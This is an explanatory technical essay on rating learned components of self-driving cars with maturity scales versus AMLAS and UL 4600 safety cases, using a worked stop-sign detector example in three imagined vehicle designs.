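# Component ratings and system safety claims for learned perception and control

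## Rating a component and claiming that a system is safe

Modern cars and some aircraft contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that finds stop signs in camera images and one that turns those images directly into steering commands. Each component is one piece of a larger system that also contains sensors, ordinary software, brakes and often a human driver.

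People deciding whether to trust a learned component can score it on a maturity scale or write a safety case. A maturity scale is a table of graded levels for how well a team has built, tested and documented a model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a clear and defensible argument, supported by evidence, for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its car is at least as safe as a careful human driver when driving in one district of one city at up to 50 km/h. Its evidence would include tests of the network that recognizes stop signs, as well as brake tests, records of map updates and trials of the system that stops the car when something goes wrong.

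The choice between these judgements matters because learned components fall far short of the reliability required of the systems that engineers now put them into. The best image classifier cited in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) correctly labels 97% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The report gives 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, as a common required error rate for a safety-critical system that contains such an algorithm. The classifier's 3% error rate is thirty million times that. The comparison is rough because the 97%, which comes from a 2019 paper, is measured per picture, while the report gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, which safety engineers usually state per hour of operation. But a camera that takes thirty pictures a second takes 108,000 in an hour, so converting the classifier's error rate to an hourly one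 would not narrow the gap.

The committee concluded that existing learning methods can't close this gap alone. Engineers therefore have to design a system that meets the target even though the component inside it doesn't. They might add radar and lidar (laser ranging) for conditions in which the camera fails, or have the car slow down when the network's estimate of its own uncertainty is high. The car's safety then depends on these additions as well as the network's accuracy, so someone has to work out how much they reduce the risk. Machine-learning research has been little help with this so far because, according to the committee, it has dealt almost entirely with components in isolation. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a related observation by Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, that machine-learning researchers have generally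 looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

### From the camera to the brakes

Paterson and colleagues describe a self-driving car as a chain of components. A camera delivers a stream of images, or frames. Pre-processing software evens out the light, removes noise and resizes each frame. An object detector then draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, for example as "car" or "stop sign". A tracking stage combines these detections with information from other sensors in a database of objects, and estimates where each object is and where it is heading. The database has limited capacity, so the software has to merge some entries and discard others. A decision component, often called the planner, uses the database to choose an action, and control electronics carry it out through the brakes, accelerator and steering.

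Any of these stages may contain learned parts. In the typical architecture that the National Academies committee reproduces, the perception stage has eight computer-vision components, each for a particular sensor or detection task. Engineers may also train the modules that fuse sensor data and locate the car. They can build the planner with conventional path-planning methods or with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, and they have a similar choice for the controller.

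Some companies have dropped the stages. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Tesla previously used a modular design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modules were much easier to debug but that the company had found it really difficult to codify human values in them. A car with an end-to-end network may have no separate stop-sign detector to score. The learned component is the whole chain from sensors to steering, so a tester mostly has to judge it by how the car drives.

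*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes one design in between. The model is trained end to end but also produces explicit objects and road elements, which separate software on the car can use to check the planned path. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end network is too opaque to trust at scale. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest here, because the standard it wants for everyone rewards its long head start.

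### A stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues use a camera-based stop-sign detector to explain AMLAS, their method for building a safety case for one learned component. It's a convenient example because everybody knows what the car should do. They set three requirements for it:

- It detects a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which such a sign stands within 80 metres.
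- It reports a stop sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

They then reduce the three to a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure, on which 1 is perfect, combines the share of real signs that the detector finds, the share of its detections that are real, and how closely its boxes fit the signs. The numbers come from a worked example, not from measurements on a real car.

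The requirements exist because of hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. These are conditions of the vehicle on the road, not of the network. If the detector misses a sign, the hazard is a car entering a junction at speed. If it reports a sign that isn't there, the hazard is a car braking for no reason in front of other traffic. Correctly identifying a sign can also be dangerous if the sign doesn't apply to the car. Paterson and colleagues describe a car on a motorway's main carriageway that stops for a sign meant only for vehicles leaving at the junction. The National Academies committee defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk falls below the level society tolerates in that setting.

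Two detectors with the same score can pose very different hazards. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h with a camera that takes thirty frames a second. It covers the last 80 metres in a little under six seconds, which gives the detector about 170 frames. A detector that misses 5% of them at random misses eight or nine, which will hardly affect the tracker. Another detector, tested on twenty signs, finds nineteen in every frame and the twentieth in none. It also misses 5% of frames if the tester pools them. The first detector is probably harmless, but the second sends the car through one stop sign in twenty. Requiring 95% detection on each sign separately would reveal the difference, which an average over the whole test set can hide.

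The detection range a car needs also depends on its speed. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop, so 80 metres leaves room for a late detection. At 100 km/h, the same braking takes about 129 metres. A detector that meets its requirement perfectly but works only within 80 metres would force the car to brake at nearly 5 metres per second squared from the first frame.

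This is why a safety claim has to name the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to operate. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from the engineering society SAE International and mentions restrictions of weather, place and time of day. The stop-sign car's ODD could be urban roads up to 50 km/h, by day, without heavy fog. Its detector could be adequate there but not on a fast rural road.

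### The same detector in three imagined cars

Now put one copy of this detector, with one score, into three cars. All three are imagined, though real vehicles have features like theirs.

The bare car has no other source of information about stop signs. If the detector misses a sign in every frame, the planner's input shows no sign and the car drives into the junction without stopping. Nothing in the design prevents this, so avoiding a collision depends on luck and the other drivers.

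The map car carries a map that lists stop signs, and its planner stops if either the map or the camera indicates one. Waymo also maps signs, kerbs and crosswalks in detail before its cars begin operating in a new area. When the detector misses a permanent sign, the map supplies it, provided that the map is up to date and the car's estimate of its own position is right. The map won't show a temporary sign that a road crew put up this morning, so the car has to rely on its camera. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a temporary stop sign as an example of what the onboard computer still has to handle in real time. The map also doesn't prevent stops for false detections, because the planner stops on the camera's evidence alone. Requiring the map and camera to agree would prevent those stops, but the car would then ignore every temporary sign.

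Instead of a map of signs, the monitor car has a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks a component during operation and responds when its input or output looks unsafe. Here the monitor triggers a controlled stop when the camera image becomes too poor to rely on, for instance because of fog. The stop is the car's fallback, which is what the system does when a component fails or the car leaves its ODD. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to show that the vehicle detects when its defined conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can do so by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a "minimum risk condition", which for a driverless car might mean standing still at the roadside.

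The monitor helps when fog makes the detector fail and the car begins to stop early enough. It doesn't help when a branch hides half the sign on a clear day, because the image as a whole looks fine. It also adds a hazard, since a car that stops unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Monitors also make mistakes. The National Academies committee gives the example of a system that may drive only on freeways, by day and in good weather, and that checks those limits with satellite positioning and computer vision. If the vision part is a learned component, the check will sometimes be wrong. The committee also wants each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm at inputs unlike the training data. It concedes that nobody can verify before deployment that the novelties in the test set resemble those the car will meet.

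Monitors in real systems may check something other than the image. The onboard layer that Waymo describes checks every path its driving software proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Whether such a layer could catch a missed stop sign depends on where it gets its information about signs. If its only source is the detector that missed the sign, it would classify a path straight through the junction as legal.

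Safety engineers give a safeguard such as the map or the monitor credit when they lower the estimated risk, or relax the requirements on another component, because that safeguard is in the design. The map car's designers might argue that their detector can miss more signs than the bare car's, since the map will supply most of them. The National Academies committee describes the same tradeoff when it says that a component's accuracy target reflects the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate and the cost of mitigating errors elsewhere. How much credit the map deserves is harder to determine, and depends on how often the map and the detector fail at the same sign.

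The detector's mean average precision is the same in all three cars, because the network and the test images are the same, but its contribution to the risk clearly changes from car to car. Paterson and colleagues write that the likelihood and impact of each type of component failure depend on the context and on the platform that carries the component. A maturity level might stay the same across the cars, like the precision score, or change, like the risk, depending on which aspects of the system around the model the scale covers.

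### Failures that appear only in the car

Which failures a test of the detector alone would never show depends largely on the kind of test. In an open-loop test, engineers run the software on recorded data. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not respond to what the car does. In a closed-loop test, usually in simulation, the system's actions change what it meets next. For example, if the car brakes, the car behind has to react.

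Suppose the detector finds the stop sign only in the last 20 metres. If engineers test it on a recording of a human driver who brakes smoothly and stops at the junction, the car is already slowing by then because the human saw the sign, and the late detection counts only as a run of missed frames. In a closed-loop test, nobody has braked. The car is still doing 50 km/h, about 1.4 seconds from the sign at that speed, and it has to brake at almost 5 metres per second squared, perhaps with another car close behind.

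Other failures come from how the parts fit together. A detection that flickers on and off lowers the score by only a few frames, but a planner that responds to each frame would brake and release repeatedly. In the AMLAS example, the onboard computer needs a lighter version of the network, with its numbers stored at lower precision, and that version may perform worse than the one that passed the tests. Paterson and colleagues therefore have engineers repeat the verification on the hardware that goes into the car. According to the National Academies committee, a learned controller that has found a highly effective way to control a complex system can still become unstable and crash it. An engineer checking the controller's outputs one at a time could easily miss this instability, since each steering command might be reasonable for the car's position while the sequence swings the car from side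 to side.

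## What maturity scales score

The three maturity scales examined here all take account of what a model is for and where it will operate, and two of them link the rigour of the work to the harm an error could cause. But none gives points for a monitor, a fallback or a redundant channel (a second source of the same information, like the map in the map car). Critics often say that maturity scales rate a model in isolation from the vehicle, which is only partly true of these three.

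### Rows and levels

The oldest of the three comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory whose engineers use simulations to study systems under conditions they can't test. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, proposed a table with six rows, which cover:

- how closely the simulated object matches the shape of the real one
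- how far the model rests on physics rather than on fitting to data
- whether the code correctly implements the mathematics
- how large the numerical errors in the solutions are
- how carefully the team has compared the results with experiments
- how thoroughly the team has examined the uncertainties

An assessor gives each row a level from 0 to 3. At Level 0 the team relies on personal judgement. Level 1 requires some informal assessment, Level 2 some formal assessment and peer review, and Level 3 formal assessment with independent reviewers throughout. Each level also includes everything the lower ones require.

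In this table, Oberkampf and colleagues assign Level 0 for physics to any model that consists entirely of statistical fits to data. A trained neural network is such a model, so a stop-sign detector would be rated Level 0 in that row however well it worked. Scoring learned components would require rewriting that row, and probably the row on shape as well.

The second scale came out of the reforms after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Its current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has eleven factors, each with levels from 0 to 4. Five concern the model's development: where its data came from, whether the code is correct, how the results compare with reality, who reviewed the work and how well the team managed it. The other six concern a particular use of the model, including how closely that use resembles earlier ones and how sensitive the results are to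 changes in the inputs.

Validation, the factor that compares results with reality, shows how the levels rise. Level 1 requires a sound concept for a clearly stated problem. At Level 2, some of the important outputs agree with measurements from a similar system. At Level 3, all the important outputs agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment. At Level 4, every output agrees with measurements on the real system in its actual operating environment, over its full range of operation. For the stop-sign detector, Level 2 might mean tests with the same camera on a different car, Level 3 tests on the intended car on a closed track, and Level 4 tests on public roads in every condition within the ODD.

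NASA (2026) has since issued a handbook with guidance on applying the standard to AI models. It recommends evidence that there are enough training data for the number of model parameters, and that the data cover unusual conditions as well as normal ones. It also recommends checking the data for coincidental patterns and making sure they aren't so clean that the model fails on noisy inputs. The guidance is for AI that predicts how a real system will respond, and NASA considers the standard less applicable to other AI, such as chatbots and transcription software. A stop-sign detector is arguably a borderline case, since it reports what is in front of the car but doesn't predict how anything will respond.

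The third scale is for machine learning from the start. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adapted the ladder that space engineers use to rate new technology. Their version has ten levels, and a review decides whether a model moves up:

- At Levels 0 to 2, researchers develop an idea and try it out on sample or simulated data.
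- At Levels 3 and 4, they write a cleaner prototype and test it on real data from a possible application.
- At Level 5, the model becomes a module of a larger product. One example is a mobile robot that produces depth images from its stereo cameras.
- At Level 6, engineers write product-quality code, and at Level 7 they integrate it with existing systems.
- At Level 8, they show that it works in its final form under the expected conditions. This can include a period in "shadow mode", in which the model runs alongside the live system without controlling anything.
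- Level 9 is deployment, with continued monitoring.

The review panel grows from the head of the research team alone at Level 0 to representatives of everyone with a stake in the product at Level 8. For the Level 7 review, Lavin and colleagues also recommend a separate scorecard for the data pipelines and tests, and mention one called the ML Testing Rubric.

Each model also has a card that records its data, results, assumptions, known edge cases and intended use. The sample card, for a model that helps pathologists examine brain tissue, lists an accuracy above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer, but the model is only at Level 4. The card also records the assumption that images in use come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and the condition that a human expert takes part.

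### Combining scores

Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against combining scores, such as those for a car's components. The levels within a row have an order, but the rows measure different things. They compare averaging the rows to estimating a chain's strength by averaging the strength of its links. They accept that managers will ask for a summary, and recommend always giving the minimum, average and maximum together. In their example, four subsystems with six scores each have a minimum of 0, an average of 1.1 and a maximum of 2, so the average alone would hide that at least one score was zero.

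The table also caps the scores for comparison with experiments and for uncertainty at two levels above the lower of the two rows for checks of the code and of the numerical errors. So if nobody has checked the numerical errors, even a perfect set of experiments scores only Level 2, because the agreement with the measurements may come partly from errors in the calculation.

NASA also discourages combining factors into a single score. It gives no partial credit, so a factor that meets all but one of the conditions for Level 3 stays at Level 2. Lavin and colleagues do give a whole system a single number, the lowest level among its parts.

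### Where the car comes in

All three scales take the intended use into account. Oberkampf and colleagues score a simulation for a particular engineering application, including the system's normal, abnormal or hostile environment. They also set a required level for each row. In their example, the scores are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the project requires 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so two rows meet the requirement and the uncertainty row falls three levels short. Swiler and Knupp (2010) write in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* that comparing the achieved and desired levels helps a team decide where to put its effort and money. The revision by Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, keeps the link to an intended application.

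A team also has to do more when an error would have more serious consequences. The headings of Oberkampf and colleagues' table associate Level 0 with low-consequence work, such as early scoping studies, and Level 3 with high-consequence decisions based on simulation, such as certification.

NASA has a separate matrix, which engineers fill in for the decision the model will support. One side grades the consequence of a bad decision, from negligible up to permanent disability or death. The other grades the model's influence on the decision, from negligible up to "controlling", where the model is the only information available. The worst combinations are red, and models in them are clear candidates for following the whole standard. If the decision could kill somebody, the model is in the red unless the engineers rely mainly on observations of the real system.

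The standard also limits how far a good record carries over to a new use. A model earns Level 4 on the use factor only if the new use falls within the validated conditions and is nearly identical to earlier uses. A detector with a long record on city streets would fall to Level 1 on motorways if the engineers judged the two uses to be substantially different.

Lavin and colleagues treat integration as a separate level. At Level 7, engineers assess the risks of the specific use to identify critical scenarios, then test them. At Level 8, they stress-test the whole system together with its learned components. Any later change to a component of a deployed system must go back to Level 7 or earlier.

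The scales take the intended use, the environment and integration into account, but they largely ignore safeguards. No level in the three scales requires a redundant channel, a runtime monitor that can intervene, or a fallback, and no team scores higher for having one. This is understandable for Sandia's table, since a simulation that engineers run at their desks doesn't need a fallback. The omission is more serious when the component being scored will help drive a car.

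Three features of the scales come close to giving a model credit for redundancy in the system. One is NASA's influence grade, which falls when engineers have other evidence, such as a second credible model or test flights of a similar system. A lower grade can reduce the demands on the model, which is a kind of credit. But the credit is for evidence behind an engineering decision, such as whether a design meets its requirements, so a spare sensor in the vehicle doesn't count.

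Level 9 of the machine-learning scale includes monitoring. Engineers log the model's inputs and outputs and watch for drift, a gradual change in the data or in what they mean. The logs go to people who can investigate and retrain the model. After a few weeks, they might find that a new design of road sign is causing detection errors. This monitoring won't stop a car that is about to drive through a junction, which is the job of a runtime monitor.

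In discussing Level 6, Lavin and colleagues note that some models can't be deployed without restrictions, which typically means putting them inside a system of rules and treating their output as advice. They present this architectural safeguard as one of the deployment decisions to make at that level, and a model with such rules around it scores no higher than one without them.

A team can partly avoid this problem by scoring a larger system. NASA recommends applying the standard to each sub-model and then to the integrated model. Its example of a complex integrated model is a spacecraft's guidance system, in which models of the sensors, controls, vehicle and environment affect one another through feedback loops. If a team scored the detector, map and planner together, tests of how they work together would count as evidence. The score would still measure only the quality of that evidence,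 not how many missed signs the map makes harmless.

### The detector scored in three cars

The machine-learning scale is the natural one to apply to the three imagined cars. Suppose the bare car is in service, with all its parts at Level 9. The engineers build the map car by adding Level 6 software that looks up signs on a map, and the monitor car by adding a small Level 5 network that recognizes foggy or otherwise bad images. The levels are invented, but the rules for combining them come from Lavin and colleagues.

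| Entry | Bare car | Map car | Monitor car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's mean average precision | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Main assumption on the card | The camera finds every sign in time | The map is current and the car knows its position | The monitor notices a bad image early enough to stop |
| Known edge case on the card | Any sign that the detector misses completely | A temporary sign that the detector misses | A half-hidden sign on a clear day |
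| Critical scenario to test | A sign that is hard to see | A sign that is missing from the map | Fog that arrives suddenly, with a car close behind |
| Level of the detector | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Level of the added part | none | 6 | 5 |
| Level of the system | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The detector drops to Level 7 in the two new cars because the engineers have changed a deployed system and have to test the detector again with the new part. This is a strict reading of the rule, since the network hasn't changed. A looser reading would leave the detector at 9, but the bottom row would be the same because the added part has the lowest level in each car.

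So the bare car scores highest, although it has no protection against a missed sign. If the map software and the fog monitor later pass all their reviews, all three cars will have the same rating, Level 9.

The cause is the rule that gives a system the lowest level among its parts. This rule makes sense when every part has to work. But the car stops at a permanent sign if either the map or the camera reports it, so adding one to the other can't make the car less likely to stop there. Under the rule, adding a part can still lower the system's level, and it can never raise it.

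It still makes sense to rate the new cars lower for a while, because an untested map might list signs that the city removed years ago and make the car stop for no reason. Level 6 correctly indicates that nobody has finished testing the map software in the car, but it doesn't measure how much safer the car will be once that testing is done.

NASA's matrix wouldn't distinguish between the three cars either. A missed stop sign can kill someone, so all three get the highest consequence grade. One could stretch the influence grade to cover the car's own decision to stop, and argue that the map lowers the detector's influence from "controlling" to "significant". But both cells are red when a death is possible, so the demands on the detector wouldn't change.

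The entries in words are more informative than the levels for an engineer writing a safety case, because they show which signs each car could still miss.

### Why use a scale at all

A team can use these scales long before there is a vehicle to test. The scale by Lavin and colleagues begins with an idea and no data. NASA split its assessment in two in 2024, partly because some teams only develop a model and leave its use to others. A supplier could therefore score the development of its detector once, and each carmaker could score its own use of it. Vehicle safety standards similarly allow a supplier to assess an element "out of context", before knowing which car it will go into.

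The same record can also serve several products. Lavin and colleagues describe a method for spotting unusual images that began as mathematical research at Level 0. At Level 5 they directed it towards finding defects in metal surfaces and examining brain tissue. The early work counted for both applications, and they had to address factories and hospitals separately only at the later levels.

Scoring also takes fairly little work. Oberkampf and colleagues say that a project manager who knows the work well can sometimes fill in the whole table, and NASA lets teams cite existing evidence without writing new documents. The expense comes from the work needed to reach a higher level. Lavin and colleagues concede that their full process may be overkill for simple models.

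Scores over time show whether a project is making progress, and scoring can be useful in itself. When Oberkampf and colleagues tried their table, they found that assessors generally didn't know many of the concepts in it and had to learn them. Asking which level a project needed also started conversations between the people who built the simulations and the people who relied on them.

Comparing scores between organizations is harder. The Sandia researchers want the people who know the work in the most detail to score it, and those people will often be its developers. The researchers warn assessors not to enter a level just because it would "look good" in a programme review. NASA lets projects adjust the labels for its levels, so two teams' numbers may not mean the same thing.

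### What a score can't tell you

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate model. Oberkampf and colleagues observed that users of their table often assumed it did, and gave a counterexample. A team studies the uncertainties in its simulation for the first time and discovers that variation in the strength of some welds has a large effect. Its uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are as accurate as before, but the person who uses them now knows about the welds. Similarly, a team that measured for the first time how many signs its detector misses in rain would deserve a higher score, even though the detector would still miss just as many.

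A high validation score implies more about accuracy on some scales than on others. On Sandia's, an excellent and independent set of tests could earn Level 3 even if it showed that the model was poor, because the score depends on how carefully the team made the comparison. On NASA's, results at Level 2 and above must "compare favorably" with measurements, by criteria that the project has specified. But the project may have specified the wrong criteria. For example, the detector that always misses one sign in twenty would meet a requirement pooled over all frames.

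A low score may only mean that evidence is missing. NASA defines Level 0 as "insufficient evidence" for every factor. An excellent detector could score 0 for the origin of its data if its supplier kept the training data secret. So could a model that anyone can download, since NASA points out that even "open" AI models often come without their training data. On the machine-learning scale, a system may also score low because its designers recently added a safeguard, as with the map car.

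The levels also can't be converted into failure rates. They only rank models, so a detector at Level 8 isn't necessarily twice as reliable as one at Level 4, and neither level gives the share of stop signs the detector misses. Experiments are needed to find out whether cars with higher-scoring components drive more safely.

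## How AMLAS and UL 4600 state a safety claim

A safety claim is about how a component or vehicle will behave in use, whereas a maturity level summarizes the work a team has done on a model. The claim must include the conditions under which it holds. AMLAS, the York method behind the stop-sign example, leads to a claim about one learned component. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a claim about the whole vehicle and everything else its safety depends on.

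### The claim at the top of an AMLAS safety case

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out its first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Under AMLAS, the top claim for the stop-sign detector would be that it satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the environment the engineers have defined.

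Four documents define what this claim means. They cover, respectively, the operating environment, the vehicle and its architecture, the detector, and the requirements allocated to the detector. The safety case also explicitly assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle gave the detector the right requirements.

Smaller claims support the top claim, and each eventually rests on evidence such as a test report. AMLAS supplies templates for this argument, and a team fills in one at each of six stages. The stages run alongside development, and a bad result can send the team back to earlier work.

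| Stage | What the team does | What it produces, besides a piece of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the vehicle's safety requirements fall on the component | The component's safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measures for testing a model | Machine-learning requirements, and a check that they keep the original meaning |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification, with a log of their origin |
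| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models and picks one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that its developers haven't used | Verification results, and reasons why the test data are adequate |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the vehicle and tests it there | A log of deployment assumptions, a report on the hardware and software, and integration test results |

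### From the junction to 95% of frames

The detector's requirements begin with what the car has to do, which is to notice a stop sign early enough to halt safely. Paterson and colleagues describe how to get from there to the detector:

1. Decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparing it with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Estimate how many stop signs it will meet in 1,000 miles. This gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.
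3. Use the camera's frame rate and the planner's rule for accepting a detection to work out in how many frames the detector must find each sign.
4. Use the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road surface to fix the distance at which detection must begin.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car is allowed to miss one sign per 1,000 miles and passes 500 signs in that distance. It can then miss 0.2% of signs. The steps for frames and distance convert this kind of limit into the requirement that the detector find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

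Paterson and colleagues don't give the numbers they started from, so a reader can't retrace the calculation. The 95% figure is also stricter than it would need to be if misses were random. If the planner needs a detection in half of the 170 or so frames of each sign, a detector that misses 30% of frames at random will almost always meet that need. The extra margin must therefore be for misses in consecutive frames.

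The limit on false detections has to prevent rear-end collisions and sudden overtaking by the drivers behind. At thirty frames a second, a 1% limit still allows about 1,000 frames an hour with an imaginary sign. A car that braked for each of them would be impossible to drive in traffic. The limit therefore makes sense only if the tracker or planner ignores a sign that appears in a single frame, but the requirement doesn't state this assumption.

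The 1.2-metre limit on position comes from the road layout and the directions in which signs face. At a complicated junction, a car that misjudges a sign's position may obey one that applies to another lane.

Engineers add safeguards to the argument at this stage, as part of the description of the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to consider redundancy when they allocate requirements, and note that redundant components without machine learning may reduce the burden on the learned one. They also let engineers count a person who supervises the component or takes over when it fails as a safeguard, but engineers should then allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

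The same detector could therefore have different requirements in the three imagined cars. The bare car would have the strictest ones, and the map car's engineers could relax theirs only for permanent signs. In the monitor car, the detector only has to work in fog thin enough for the monitor to let the car keep driving. But the monitor is a small network, so the note about components without machine learning doesn't cover it. The engineers would need evidence for the monitor, perhaps a separate AMLAS safety case, before relying on it.

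### From three requirements to one score

A detector draws boxes on an image, so engineers can't directly test whether it places a sign within 1.2 metres on the road. In the requirements stage, they instead choose measures they can compute from the boxes. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90 because this one number reflects all three requirements. This metric measures how well a box fits by dividing the area the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover.

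This translation loses some information. A detector assigns a confidence to each box, and the car ignores boxes below some threshold. Mean average precision summarizes performance over many thresholds, but the car uses only one, so two detectors that both score 0.90 can miss very different numbers of signs on the road. The score also depends on the test images. If every image contains a stop sign, the test can't measure how often the detector falsely detects one on an empty road.

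The position requirement is even harder to translate. Paterson and colleagues would calculate distances from the images and show that a box that fails the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But a safety argument needs to show the reverse, that a detector that breaks the limit also fails the score. This probably holds for sideways errors, because a standard stop sign is about 75 centimetres wide and a box 1.2 metres off to the side doesn't touch it. It doesn't hold for errors along the road, because a box can fit the sign perfectly in the image while the software places the sign several metres too near or too far.

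Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold can rarely represent safe performance, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. AMLAS requires the team to check its translation of system safety requirements into requirements for the learned component. Experts can review the translation, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose detector only just meets the requirements and see how it behaves. For the stop-sign car, they could make the simulated detector miss 5% of frames, with the misses spread at random in some runs and all at one sign in others.

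The score also has to hold as conditions change. In the example, these conditions are rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly the sign is damaged. Each has three or four settings, which makes 1,728 combinations. The team needs sample images for every combination that can occur.

### Data, training and verification

AMLAS requires data to be relevant to the vehicle's surroundings, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete across the operating conditions. In the example, the car will drive in the UK but the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove those with irrelevant signs. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. The images were taken with a different camera from the one on the car, and the team argues that the two perform comparably. Each of these decisions goes into the safety case,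 where a reviewer can dispute it.

The team starts from a network that worked in an autonomous truck and trains many candidate models. Several meet the requirements, and the team must choose between one that misses slightly fewer signs and one that reports slightly fewer signs that aren't there. The choice depends on the vehicle, since a car that other traffic follows closely may need fewer false stops, while the bare car needs fewer misses.

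Verification uses data that the developers haven't used and that deliberately include more difficult cases than ordinary driving does, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. In the example, the team aims for a detector that spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. The team also uses a tool that adds simulated fog to images, and in an illustrative graph the detector's score drops below 0.90 when the fog passes 0.5 on the tool's scale. If fog in normal driving never gets thicker than that, the team can argue that the detector meets its requirement. Otherwise, the team needs a better detector, a narrower ODD or a monitor.

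### Monitoring after deployment

The team then records the assumptions that must hold in the finished car, including the types of sensor, the computer, the software libraries and the inputs the network is likely to receive. It checks these assumptions against the real hardware and repeats the tests on it.

One claim in this part of the argument is that an assurance process throughout the system's life will acceptably manage any violation of those assumptions. Monitoring supports this claim. Online monitoring checks whether the component meets its safety requirements during operation. When it doesn't, the rest of the system has to recover, for instance by switching to another component or mode of operation. Paterson and colleagues cite work by Denney and Pai, who defined warning indicators and recovery actions for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis with the help of a neural network.

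A car can't easily tell that it has missed a sign, because it has no correct answer to compare with. The monitor therefore measures image quality, and engineers use the fog level from the verification tests to decide when it has to trigger a stop. If the monitor tolerates fog up to 0.7 on the same scale, the car will drive in conditions where its detector falls short of its requirement. In an AMLAS case that includes a monitor, the monitor's fog limit has to agree with the limit from the verification tests.

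Offline monitoring looks for changes that make the requirements out of date. Paterson and colleagues report an example from a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it sometimes classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. The designers hadn't identified this hazardous condition, so the team had to reconsider its hazard analysis.

### What AMLAS leaves to others

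Paterson and colleagues state that the claim is about a component. The process does not cover testing and safety assessment of the whole system, though any safe deployment includes them. It also assumes that the detector has the right requirements, including that 95% is the right number for this car. The evidence for that assumption belongs in what Hawkins and colleagues call the safety case for the overall system.

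For that, Paterson and colleagues say, engineers have to combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system. They name SACE, York's guidance on the safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments, which covers the safety case for a complete system. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues similarly argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes remain useful for autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

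The other companion they name is ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the requirements were incomplete or the technology has limits. It would cover a camera that can't see a sign through fog, while ISO 26262, the older standard on malfunctions in vehicles, would cover a camera that stops sending images.

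AMLAS mainly deals with supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples before deployment. The evidence for AMLAS comes mostly from worked examples. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists published cases on wildfire detection from satellites, emergency braking for pedestrians and sepsis treatment. A user from a space company says the company first applied AMLAS to a simulated wildfire mission. These cases suggest that teams can follow the process, but they don't show whether vehicles with an AMLAS safety case crash less.

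### UL 4600 and the risk of the whole item

UL 4600, first published in April 2020 by the standards organization Underwriters Laboratories (UL), begins with the vehicle. A voting draft by UL (2019) contains nearly the same text as the first edition. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), changed the requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking, so quotations from the draft on these subjects may be out of date. The third edition is current. It added examples for autonomous trucks, according to the publisher's announcement, UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

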